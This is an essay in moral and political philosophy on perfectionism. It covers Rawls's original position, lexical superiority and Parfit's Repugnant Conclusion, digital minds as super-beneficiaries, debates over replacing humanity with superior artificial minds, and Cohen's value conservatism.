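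Laborde (2024), in *A perfectionist original position?*, doubts that the liberties would survive in Tahzib's version of the original position. Her example is Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members killed themselves together in 1997. Parties who fear ending up in a wretched way of life might want the state to stop such a cult from recruiting or meeting in public, which would restrict religious freedom for the sake of flourishing. Tahzib replies that religion is a matter of reasonable disagreement and so deserves special protection. But he thinks people can reasonably make judgements about flourishing, and Laborde sees nothing in his version that exempts religion from those judgements. Rawls's parties protect religious liberty because they have an interest in forming and revising their own idea of a good life, even a poor one. Tahzib hasn't shown that his parties would give this interest priority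 over flourishing.

So the original position doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because its results depend on what the parties care about. But Laborde's example is a reason to side with Rawls for people who are more confident in religious liberty than in any theory of flourishing.

### Moderate perfectionism and public money

Most perfectionists who write about politics today support policies that cost taxpayers money but don't restrict their religion or speech. Mang and Chan (2022), in *Perfectionism*, give examples such as subsidies for museums, free libraries, nature conservation and lessons about the harm that drugs do. According to *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson is among those who support moderate measures because they think a more careful account of coercion and legitimacy permits them. Arneson discusses the opposing view in "Liberal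 Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy", an essay in Wall and Klosko's edited collection *Perfectionism and Neutrality*.

The distinction between kinds of coercion weakens Rawls's argument from risk. Someone in the original position who agrees to religious persecution for the sake of excellence might lose what she cares about most. If she agrees to a small tax for orchestras and turns out to hate music, she loses a few pounds a year, whereas she may lose much more if she refuses and turns out to be a composer. Rawls can answer that music lovers are free to fund an orchestra themselves, but they may be too few or too poor to do so. He also cannot object simply that the tax takes money from unwilling people, because he allows taxes of that kind when they help the worst off, so his objection has to be to the tax's purpose.

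In *Rawlsian Perfectionism*, Wall (2013) argues that Rawls's own theory supports state policies that promote excellence. Rawls holds that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. He also counts the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. Wall combines these claims to argue that if people gain self-respect by doing difficult things that others appreciate, a just state has a reason to make such activities available. The argument is attractive, but it may support less than a perfectionist wants. A bowling club might do as much for its members' self-respect as an institute does for its mathematicians, in which case self-respect gives the state no reason to prefer the institute.

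In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall also considers the later argument that a state disrespects reasonable citizens if it favours an idea of the good life that they reject. He distinguishes respecting a person's ability to reason from respecting her present opinions. A government that supports astronomy over astrology and explains why treats astrologers as people who can change their minds. Martha Nussbaum thinks this underestimates how much people's deepest beliefs are part of who they are. A state that disparages those beliefs, she argues, suggests that the believers are worth less. Her point is stronger for religion than for astrology or opera, which are central to few people's sense of who they are.

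Wall suggests a limited kind of neutrality that a perfectionist could accept. If reason can't rank two good ways of life that citizens follow, the state should be neutral in its support for them. It might then have to treat music and mathematics evenly, but it could still discourage heroin.

Nagel's view that a society should foster the best things, and not only spread what is good enough, is a further argument for public support. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), he acknowledges that a society can produce the best work only if it makes use of natural differences in talent, lets people specialise, gives some of them a more advanced education than others, and accepts unequal accomplishments. Spending £10 million on music lessons for every child or on a conservatory for the most gifted would do some good either way, but only the conservatory is likely to produce a great violinist.

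Under Rawls's principles, economic inequalities have to benefit the worst off, so the conservatory would need to be justified by its benefit to them or funded by willing donors. Nagel thinks that some things have value beyond their value for particular people, and that a society can legitimately pursue it. But he also thinks that impartial concern for everyone should be the dominant value in politics, which makes him a moderate perfectionist in Rawls's sense. He and Rawls could agree to fund much of the same music, and would disagree mainly about whether people who neither want it nor benefit from it should help to pay. Rawls's argument strongly protects these people from losing their liberty, but only weakly from having to pay a modest amount.

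### Fair terms and new beings

The parties in the original position already belong to a society. In Scanlon's description, they know that they are contemporaries and that cooperation among them is possible and necessary. They are choosing "the basic terms of cooperation for their society" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). World C contains a single superb mind with nobody to cooperate with, so the question of fair terms doesn't arise. Rawls's argument therefore doesn't help us decide whether C is better or worse than a world of a hundred ordinary people.

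The argument also leaves open which beings people should create. Everyone behind the veil of ignorance knows that she exists, so no one has to worry that a principle will prevent her from being born. Adding everyone who might ever exist to the original position would change this, but the parties would then be choosing who gets to exist rather than how to live together.

On Rawls's view, a superhuman mind with aims of its own and a capacity for a sense of justice would be a moral person, and in a shared society it would have the same basic liberties as human beings. Its greater excellence wouldn't entitle it to more, or allow it to take away their liberty for the sake of its work. But people deciding whether to create such a mind could still count its excellence as a reason to do so.

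## Goods that no quantity of lesser goods can outweigh

Rawls objected that strict perfectionists need a way to add up the values of very different achievements. Some perfectionists deny that the highest goods belong in a sum with lesser ones. They give the best things absolute priority, so that losing Mozart's music would be worse than losing any amount of pleasant background music. The main attraction of this view is that it avoids an unwelcome result about population.

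### Muzak and potatoes

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) compares two possible worlds. One has ten billion people, all with an extremely high quality of life. The other, which he calls Z, has vastly more people, whose lives are barely worth living. Nothing bad happens to them, but the only good things they have are potatoes and muzak, a bland kind of recorded music. If Z contains enough people, it has more total well-being, so anyone who ranks worlds by total well-being must say that Z is better. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion.

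Squaring the scores of excellent lives, or giving them any other finite extra weight, doesn't prevent this, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Hurka's 1993 book. The extra weight only raises the number of people Z needs.

The same problem arises within one life. Parfit imagines choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. Each day of the eternity has the same small value, so if values add up, the eternity must eventually be worth more than the century. Parfit would still choose the century, and he denies that any amount of muzak could be as good for him.

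Parfit considers a similar claim about worlds, which he calls Perfectionism. On this view, losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. The best things in life are the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationship, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. He distinguishes Perfectionism from Elitism, the view that the condition of the best-off people matters most, and he finds that view monstrous. If everyone in Z heard Mozart once and otherwise had only muzak, nobody there would be well off, but he would find it less repugnant to call Z better.

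Parfit needs perfectionism to resist an argument that reaches Z through a series of apparent improvements. The argument starts with a world of two groups, both very well off. It would seem better if everyone in these groups had been slightly better off and a great many other people had also existed, with less good but worthwhile lives. It would also seem better if the best-off group then lost a little and an equally large group among the worse off gained far more. Repeating these two kinds of step eventually leads to Z.

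Parfit sees little hope of rejecting the first kind of step, but perfectionism lets him reject a step of the second kind if Mozart's music is lost in it. In his example, Haydn's music is lost next, then Venice, then Verona. He has to object early in the series because, near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and it would be absurd to refuse great benefits to the worst off to save that.

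This priority also needs some account of suffering. Parfit rejects the Nietzschean view that preventing great suffering always matters less than preserving the best things, and he sets the problem aside by assuming that his imagined worlds contain no great suffering. But a life can also be barely worth living because it contains both wonderful and terrible things. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, calls a world of such lives Roller-Coaster Z and doesn't discuss it further. If its people hear Mozart, love their friends and spend years in agony, a large enough number of them will have more of the best things than the ten billion people in the smaller world. A perfectionist who wants to rank the smaller world higher must then appeal to the agony in the larger one.

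### Strong and weak superiority

Lexical superiority is the relation of one good to another when no quantity of the second can outweigh the first. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two forms of it:

- One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other.
- One good is *weakly superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other.

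W.D. Ross accepted strong superiority when he wrote that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Cardinal Newman took a similar view of bad things, since he thought one venial sin was worse than extreme agony for all mankind. James Griffin finds a weaker claim plausible, that fifty years at a very high level of well-being are better than any number of years barely worth living. This leaves open whether a single excellent day would also be better.

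Weak superiority is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A perfectionist can say that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of lives like those in Z without saying the same of one excellent life.

### A break between neighbours

Parfit worried that the good things in life don't fall into separate categories. Haydn isn't as good as Mozart but is very good, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz develop this worry by proving that in any finite series of goods, if the first is weakly superior to the last, then at least one good is weakly superior to the next. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, so the theorem also applies when the first good is strongly superior to the last.

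Suppose that ten hours of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak. The proof then goes as follows.

1. Compare Mozart with Haydn. If some amount of Mozart is better than any amount of Haydn, there is a break between these neighbours and the proof is finished.
2. If there is no break here, then for every amount of Mozart, some amount of Haydn is at least as good. Let 15 hours of Haydn be at least as good as ten hours of Mozart.
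3. Ten hours of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak, so 15 hours of Haydn are too. Haydn is therefore weakly superior to muzak.
4. Compare Haydn with the next composer in the same way. Either there is a break between them, or the next composer is also weakly superior to muzak.
5. Continue down the series. If no break has appeared by the last composer before muzak, that composer is weakly superior to muzak, and the break is there.

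A numerical example shows why adding more steps doesn't help. Suppose there are several kinds of music, each a little worse than the one before, and ten hours of each kind match one hour of the kind before it. The middle column of the table shows how many hours of each kind match one hour of the first. In the last column, no amount of the fourth kind can match an hour of the third.

| Kind of music | Hours needed if every step costs tenfold | Hours needed with a break after the third kind |
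|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 100 | 100 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | No amount is enough |
| Fifth | 10,000 | No amount is enough |

With $n$ kinds and no break, it takes $10^{n-1}$ hours of the last kind to match an hour of the first. For 21 kinds that is $10^{20}$ hours, which is finite, so a larger amount of the last kind is better than an hour of the first. The result would be the same if each step required a million times as many hours instead of ten. To hold that no amount of the last kind of music can outweigh the first, a perfectionist needs at least one step for which no quantity is enough. Yet adjacent kinds, such as the third and fourth, may differ only slightly, and it's hard to believe that a slight difference could matter so much.

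### Replies to the proof

One response is to give up superiority. Another, described by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, is to accept the break but deny that it is as drastic as it sounds. Their example has three goods, and each further item of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before.

| Good | Value of one | Value of two | Value of three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
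| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One item of the first good is worth 5, while no number of the third is worth more than 4, so the first is strongly superior to the third. But three of the second are better than one of the first, and three of the third are better than one of the second, so no good is strongly superior to its neighbour. As the theorem requires, there is still weak superiority between neighbours, since two of the first (worth 7.5) are better than any number of the second. All the values are finite, and the differences between neighbours are modest. *Millian Superiorities*, an earlier paper by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, concluded that abrupt breaks are unavoidable but less drastic than philosophers had thought.

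To say this, a perfectionist must reject what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Weak Independence, the principle that replacing one part of a whole with something at least as good always leaves the whole at least as good. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato 2026) shows that, given this principle, if some number of units of one good is better than any amount of another, then a single unit is too. Suppose no amount of muzak can match ten hours of Mozart. If 1,000 hours of muzak were as good as one hour of Mozart, the ten hours could be swapped for muzak one at a time, and the resulting 10,000 hours would be at least as good as the ten hours of Mozart. So no amount of muzak can match even one hour of Mozart. The series must then contain a good of which a single hour is better than any amount of its neighbour, a much more drastic break.

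Hurka's view that each further truth of the same kind adds less conflicts with Weak Independence. A law of physics is worth more than a telephone number, but someone who knows hundreds of similar laws could lose by swapping the only telephone number she knows for one more law. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves suggest that breaks are easier to accept if well-being includes perfectionist goods than if it consists of pleasures that differ slightly in intensity.

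The idea that additional goods have diminishing value is less convincing when applied across lives. Parfit objects that the thousandth person in agony matters as much as the first, and he doubts that good lives can plausibly be treated differently. A perfectionist might appeal to single-peak perfection, but that rule suits discoveries best, and the Repugnant Conclusion concerns whole lives.

Parfit's 2016 reply relies on goods that people can compare only imprecisely. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, but it would be odd to call them precisely equal. Unlike precise equality, imprecise equality is not transitive. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writer's career is worse than the second's. This blocks step 2 of the proof, because even if ten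 hours of Mozart are not better than some amount of Haydn, the Haydn may not be at least as good. Parfit can therefore replace the sharp break with zones in which goods are imprecisely equal.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that a milder break remains even without the assumption that all goods are comparable. For some pair of neighbours, no amount of the second good is *better* than a certain amount of the first. This is easier to accept, since the two might be incomparable, but it still limits what a larger quantity can make up for. *Imprecise lexical superiority and the (slightly less) Repugnant Conclusion* (2018) presses the objection with a conclusion nearly identical to Parfit's original one, and argues that his view doesn't avoid repugnance.

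Vagueness would explain why nobody can find the break, but not how a slight loss of quality could be beyond any compensation, which was the surprising part. Perhaps there is no particular composer after whom quantity stops being enough, just as there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. But a perfectionist can't dismiss Parfit's 1986 argument as another puzzle about vagueness, because the steps in his argument are supposed to make things better, whereas the steps in the baldness puzzle supposedly make no difference.

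Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, thinks that philosophers can resist the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion without appealing to vagueness or incomparability. In the version Parfit discussed in 2016, the premise is that enough extra people can always make up for a slight fall in everyone's quality of life. Broome points out that these falls may become smaller and smaller. If quality starts at 100 and falls by 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, it never drops below 80. So even if extra people could compensate for each fall, the Repugnant Conclusion wouldn't follow.

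This reply is correct, but a finite series that does reach the bottom still contains a break. Broome accepts the break. He sees nothing implausible in enough excellent lives outranking any number of lives barely worth living, and he thinks the stronger premise that would rule this out only looks attractive at first. He may be right about lives, but a perfectionist who wants to make the same claim for a single hour of Mozart needs strong superiority, which is much harder to defend.

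### A monster that turns resources into excellence

Giving priority to the highest goods has different consequences if people aren't the best at producing them. Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more happiness from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. If the only aim is to maximise total happiness, everyone should give the monster everything. Parfit found this objection weak, because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, and nobody can imagine such a life. He regarded Z as a utility monster that people can imagine, because its huge total comes from the number of lives.

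In a perfectionist version, a being turns resources into excellence instead of happiness. Suppose ten people and one superhuman mind divide 1,000 units of resources, such as energy, laboratories or teachers' time. Each person gains one point of perfection from each unit, up to a maximum of 100, while the mind has no maximum. The table gives the results for an efficient mind, which gains two points from each unit, and an inefficient one, which gains half a point.

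| Who gets the resources | Sum, efficient mind | Maximax, efficient mind | Sum, inefficient mind | Maximax, inefficient mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten people | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Half to the people, half to the mind | 1,500 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| The mind | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |

If perfection simply adds up, the mind should get everything when it is more efficient than people and nothing when it is less efficient. Under maximax, which counts only the best individual's perfection, it should get everything in both cases. The inefficient mind wastes half of what it receives, but it reaches 500 points, and no human can pass 100. (The human limit matters here. If one person could also use all 1,000 units and reach 1,000 points, maximax would favour her over the inefficient mind.)

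Maximizing the sum is less harsh on people if their first few resources do them a lot of good. Suppose that each of a person's first ten units, which provide food and schooling, produces three points. The sum is then highest when the ten people get 100 units between them and the efficient mind gets the other 900, for a total of 2,100 points. That is 100 more than if the mind got everything. Maximax would still give the mind all 1,000 units, because it would then reach 2,000 points instead of 1,800. Maximizing the sum would also give the mind everything if it got four points from every unit.

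Superiority can make efficiency irrelevant even without assuming maximax. Suppose that the mind's achievements are strongly superior to ours and that each new one is worth as much as the last. One more of them would outweigh everything people could do with the same resources, even if it used up a continent's electricity. A perfectionist who thinks no amount of muzak can outweigh Mozart's music has to consider a mind whose music is as far above Mozart's as Mozart's is above muzak.

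She is in a better position if superiority comes from diminishing value. Suppose the mind's achievements are worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and human achievements, which are of a different kind, start at 2. If the two kinds add together, the mind's first two achievements should come first, but its third would add only 1.25, so the next resources should go to people. This argument protects some human achievement for the sake of variety, but it doesn't protect every person, because each further human achievement also adds less value.

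### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers could one day run minds rather like Nozick's utility monster. They consider the word "monster" potentially offensive, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A "super-patient" is a being with superhuman moral status. Super-beneficiaries could have very strong claims even if their moral status were only equal to ours. The argument assumes that a suitably designed AI system could be conscious.

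They answer Parfit's doubt about the monster by arguing that a digital mind could surpass us in several ways more ordinary than being unimaginably happy. Software is easy to copy, and a digital mind may need far fewer resources than a human body. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, they would have 120 times as much life between them. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, the mathematician's thirty years of work on her theorem would take about eleven days.

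Shulman and Bostrom also consider objective goods, which matter most to perfectionists. Their digital "super-achievers" would pursue ever more elaborate hierarchies of plans without losing motivation or concentration. They base this on an account of achievement by Hurka and John Tasioulas. On Bradford's account, a mind that never had to struggle to stay motivated might achieve less than they suppose. A digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motive to do right. It could also have more and deeper friendships, if friendship consists of things like loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. But part of what people value in a friend may be that her time and attention are limited.

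They are less sure about views on which a being flourishes by realising its own nature. A digital mind could exercise its characteristic capacities as well as a person does, but it's unclear what it would mean to do so to a radically superhuman degree. Narrow perfectionism therefore supports the idea of a super-beneficiary less than broad perfectionism does.

The best size for these minds depends on how well-being grows with the resources needed to build them. If well-being grows more slowly than resources, the greatest total will come from vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Hurka's scoring rule for organised beliefs favours giant minds. If the resources needed rise in proportion to the number of beliefs, one mind with a tree of 1,023 beliefs produces nearly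 four times as much value per unit of resources as 146 minds with a tree of seven each.

### Sharing with them

Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian who shared a world with super-beneficiaries would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once it stopped being useful. Most people accept moral limits that forbid taking what others own, but those limits don't settle who should get public money or unclaimed natural resources. Digital minds might have the stronger claim to both.

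If digital minds multiply quickly and have as strong a claim to a universal basic income as people have, an equal payment must fall until it is too small to keep a human alive. Payments that aim at equal benefit would be no better for people, because the money that supports one person for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Majority voting would also give control of taxes and property law to whichever group could copy itself fastest.

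People might claim a special privilege for humans, perhaps by arguing that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar arguments have served to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. The appeal to community may not exclude digital minds either, since people could have closer ties to an AI system that works beside them than to strangers on another continent. They also discuss two principles of non-discrimination, which hold that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status.

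These principles still permit rules about copying. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how often they did it, or require parents to put up money for each child first. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom think rules that would be acceptable for humans with such powers may also be acceptable for digital minds.

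"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian who adds up well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything. That estimate assumes digital minds will make the world enormously richer than it is now, and it depends heavily on how much richer. Since each side gives up little, both have reason to prefer the compromise to the risk of getting nothing.

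A perfectionist who adds up excellence could accept the same bargain for the same reasons. So could a defender of maximax who isn't certain of her theory, since the best mind would lose only about 0.01% of its perfection if its perfection is proportional to its resources. Someone who gives the highest goods absolute priority can't accept the bargain for those reasons. If the mind's achievements are strongly superior to ours and don't diminish in value, the few it would lose outweigh everything humans could do with their share. She would need another reason to accept the bargain, such as doubt about her own view or a principle of fairness to people.

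The compromise also has to last after digital minds become more numerous and more capable than people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of the digital minds created are well off and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They compare protecting humans with the support societies already give the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they see a possible objection to designing minds to consent. Few people mind when parents teach their children to respect existing customs, but many would object to putting that respect into children's genes.

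## Replacing what exists with something better

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave humans a small share of the world's resources. If digital minds would do more with every unit, why should humans keep even that? The claim that those minds are more excellent than ours doesn't settle the matter. To conclude that they should replace us, a perfectionist needs at least five premises:

1. One scale of excellence applies to every kind of mind, and the new minds rank above us on it.
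2. People ought to bring about as much excellence as they can.
3. Humans and the new minds can't both exist, or can't do so without humans using resources that would produce more excellence elsewhere.
4. No moral limit forbids people to end humanity for the sake of this gain.
5. The exchange loses nothing of value that the gain doesn't make up for.

A perfectionist can reject the first premise by judging each being as a member of its own kind, and can reject the second and fourth by accepting permissions and limits. The third depends on the facts. If there is plenty of energy and land, a human mathematician and a superhuman one can work in different places. Value conservatives dispute the fifth, because they think there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it.

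### A case for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should one day arrange its own extinction. He thinks people will eventually be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently. He assumes that such creatures could be conscious, fall in love and appreciate mathematics, and that their designers could leave out the flaws that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

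Shiller's main premise is that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it with a principle about harm that most people accept. It would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own economic gain, even though the people who suffered from it would owe their existence to our choice. Shiller doubts that anyone can accept this principle and reject the one about benefits, because in both cases the choice determines which of two groups will exist and makes no particular future person's life better or worse. He adds that most policies affecting the far future do both good and harm, so counting only the harms might require people to reject policies that do good overall.

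Shiller's proposal for replacing humanity involves no killing or coercion. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

He answers three objections. The first is that obstacles and imperfections make human lives better, as Bradford's account of achievement suggests. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles are good for them, and that it would be remarkable luck if human life already had the best mix. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. He thinks that building new creatures will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even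 perfected humans would need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary much more than humans do, and that a token human population would be enough if the species is worth preserving.

If, as that last reply implies, a few thousand humans would add something valuable while using almost no resources, the argument supports shrinking humanity but not ending it.

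Shiller thinks artificial creatures should replace us because their lives would be better for them, and their intelligence matters only as part of such a life. A perfectionist can make a similar argument from excellence instead of welfare, but it is less persuasive. It could favour minds that are brilliant but miserable, or that feel nothing at all. Its main premise is also harder to accept, since fewer people would think it wrong to live comfortably if this left our descendants happy but less accomplished. So the charge of favouring replacement applies at least as much to welfare maximisers as to perfectionists.

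### Particular value and personal value

Shiller grants that a sceptic might call our value irreplaceable, but he can't see what in us would be irreplaceable apart from our natural origin. The Marxist philosopher G.A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gives an answer that doesn't require humans to have any special feature. He defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could take its place, and describes two ways of valuing a thing that support this bias.

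A person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo carved it from a unique material and could make an even more beautiful *Eve* only by destroying *David* and reusing the material. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone. Someone who happily makes the exchange values the statue only for the beauty it contains.

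A person can also value something for its relation to her. A woman may keep her wedding dress, although shops sell finer ones, because she wore it at her wedding. Pugh and colleagues suspect that this second kind of valuing explains much of the force of the first. If Michelangelo finished *Eve* this morning and this afternoon thinks of a better statue he could make from the same material, destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, because although *Eve* exists and is beautiful, no one has a history with it.

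According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen thought both kinds of valuing gave reasons to preserve human beings. Humans have a certain kind of value, and besides, "they are us". He wouldn't even want to remove all our bad traits. If genetic engineers could eliminate envy, he would hesitate, partly because such traits belong to the package that makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. (Envy is perhaps not the best advertisement for this view.)

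He thinks justice always outweighs the bias toward keeping existing things, and that a large enough gain in value can outweigh it too, though people should still regret what they have lost.

### What a limited bias can protect

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, states this limit as a condition. If $x$ is the value of the existing thing, $y$ is the value of the replacement, and $\Delta(x)$ is the extra weight that $x$ has as the particular thing it is, people should replace it only if

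$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

Suppose the existing thing is worth 100 and the bias is worth 20.

| Value of the replacement | Gain | Bias | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 20 | Keep the original |
| 1,000 | 900 | 20 | Replace it |

A conservative would need a bias of at least 900, nine times the value of the thing itself, to refuse the second replacement. This is a serious weakness if she wants to defend humanity, because a modest bias only protects us from slightly better successors, and the replacement argument is usually about minds far better than ours.

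Cohen never said how large the bias should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a blog post on a draft of Cohen's essay, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. A conservative could set the bias at 900 in humanity's case, but she would need a reason for the figure other than her wish to keep humanity.

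Bader raises further problems for treating the bias as additional value. Suppose someone replaces the thing worth 100 with the one worth 110. Before the exchange, the original counts for 120 and the replacement for 110, so the exchange looks like a mistake. Once the replacement exists, the bias adds 20 to its value too, and it counts for 130. On this view, people should dread the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards.

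They also can't always correct such a mistake. Suppose a third thing is worth 125. Replacing the original with it would have been right, since the gain of 25 exceeds the bias of 20. But once someone has wrongly chosen the thing worth 110, switching to the third would gain only 15, so she should keep what she has.

Bader also asks whether there is a matching bias against existing bad things. If there is, and it makes them count as 5 worse than they are, people should replace something worth −10 with something worth −12, because the existing thing counts as −15. They should then replace that with something worth −14, and so on. Each replacement would look like an improvement but make things worse.

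He concludes that conservatives would do better to say that existing things have a status which people must respect. A conservative who does this no longer needs to find 900 extra points. But she now appeals to a limit on what people may destroy, which is the fourth premise of the replacement argument, and she has to say what that limit forbids when nobody destroys anyone.

### Explanations of the bias

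Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, can explain much of Cohen's evidence without any conservative principle. Sass sets out their answer in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, though he rejects it. A thing's history can add to its final value, the value it has for its own sake. For example, the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth more than an identical pen from the same shop. If a historic building gets 80 points for its beauty and 40 for its history, people should keep it rather than replace it with a modern building worth 110, because the historic building is better. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that such examples don't favour Cohen's thesis over ordinary theories of value, although it describes another case that does, at least for readers who share his attitude.

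Sass thinks the consequentialist answer overlooks a difference between keeping and creating. Suppose the reason to keep an existing cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to build such a cathedral 90, and the reason to build a theme park 95. A town with neither should build the theme park, but a town with a cathedral shouldn't demolish it to make room for a theme park. Sass supposes that a new cathedral would have acquired the same historical significance by the time the theme park opened, so greater historical significance can't explain why the reason to keep a cathedral is stronger than the reason to build one. He explains the difference by respect for a cultural heritage, which people can violate by demolishing a cathedral but not by failing to build one. He accepts that other duties can outweigh this respect, as when a town urgently needs the site for a hospital.

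A maximiser who accepts the consequentialist answer can count humanity's history among the losses from replacing us. But the new minds would make their own history, and if they also kept our cathedrals and studied our books, much of the value of our history would survive.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three conservative principles. Existential conservatism, his name for Cohen's view, applies to every existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Nebel thinks it applies to too much, because it implies there is reason to preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly more pleasant one is available. It also favours whatever happens to exist now. If All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, had just become a Christian rock label, existential conservatism would give some reason to keep the new All Souls and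 none to restore the old one.

Nebel also doubts that conservatism follows from the point about containers. Suppose a collector loses one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. The collector may care about each dress for its own sake and still have no strong reason to regret the loss.

Samuel Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism applies to valuable things that we actually value. Valuing something partly involves seeing reasons to preserve it. Scheffler adds that people can value only what they are acquainted with, so they can't value a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This view accounts for the chalk drawing, since people value it partly as something that will fade, and the college, since its members are still attached to the old one. But Nebel thinks it leaves out too much. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature,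 yet he has some reason to save them. People also have reason to preserve distant planets that nobody has seen, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones.

*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) gives attachment a more psychological role. People become attached to the things that make up part of their lives, and severing those attachments hurts. This is a reason to keep things, but it concerns the welfare of the people who are attached, so it weakens if the attachment fades before the thing is lost.

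Nebel's own principle, object-affecting conservatism, applies to things worth caring about for their own sakes, and people are the clearest example. We have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, preserving it is good for it. A woman benefits from living longer if that makes her life as a whole better. But Nebel accepts the common view that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, so we have no reason to create a better person for that person's own sake. This explains why someone who already exists isn't interchangeable with a better person who might exist.

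The same view also threatens the case for creating the superior mind. If that mind gains nothing by coming into existence, its 1,000 points favour creating it only if excellence can be good without being good for anyone. Hurka thinks it can. Nebel finds this idea, which he traces to Moore, deeply unattractive because it treats goodness as something like mass and people as places where some of it is located.

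His principle works less well for *David*, because it applies only if things can be good or bad *for* a statue. Crisp denied that anything can be good or bad for a Vermeer. Nebel is inclined to think that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, but he doesn't insist on it.

### The reversal test

Perhaps people who share Cohen's attitude are just used to what they have. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord cite an experiment in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had. It's unlikely that nearly all the students in each group happened to get the gift they would have chosen, so many of them seem to have preferred it because it was already theirs.

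Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising a certain quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, she should explain why the present level can't be improved on. If she can't, there is reason to suspect that she is biased. They had in mind people who oppose making humans more intelligent and would be just as opposed to making them less intelligent.

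The same question applies to replacement. Someone who objects to successors with 1,000 points for excellence in place of our 100 would surely object even more to successors with 10. Why should 100, the level evolution happened to reach, be the best? She might mention the difficulty and danger of changing, but Bostrom and Ord have a second test that removes these reasons. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and people take a permanent treatment that cancels its effect. Years later the poison disappears by itself, so they will become more intelligent than they have ever been unless they reverse the treatment. If they wouldn't reverse it, they probably don't believe that greater intelligence is worse.

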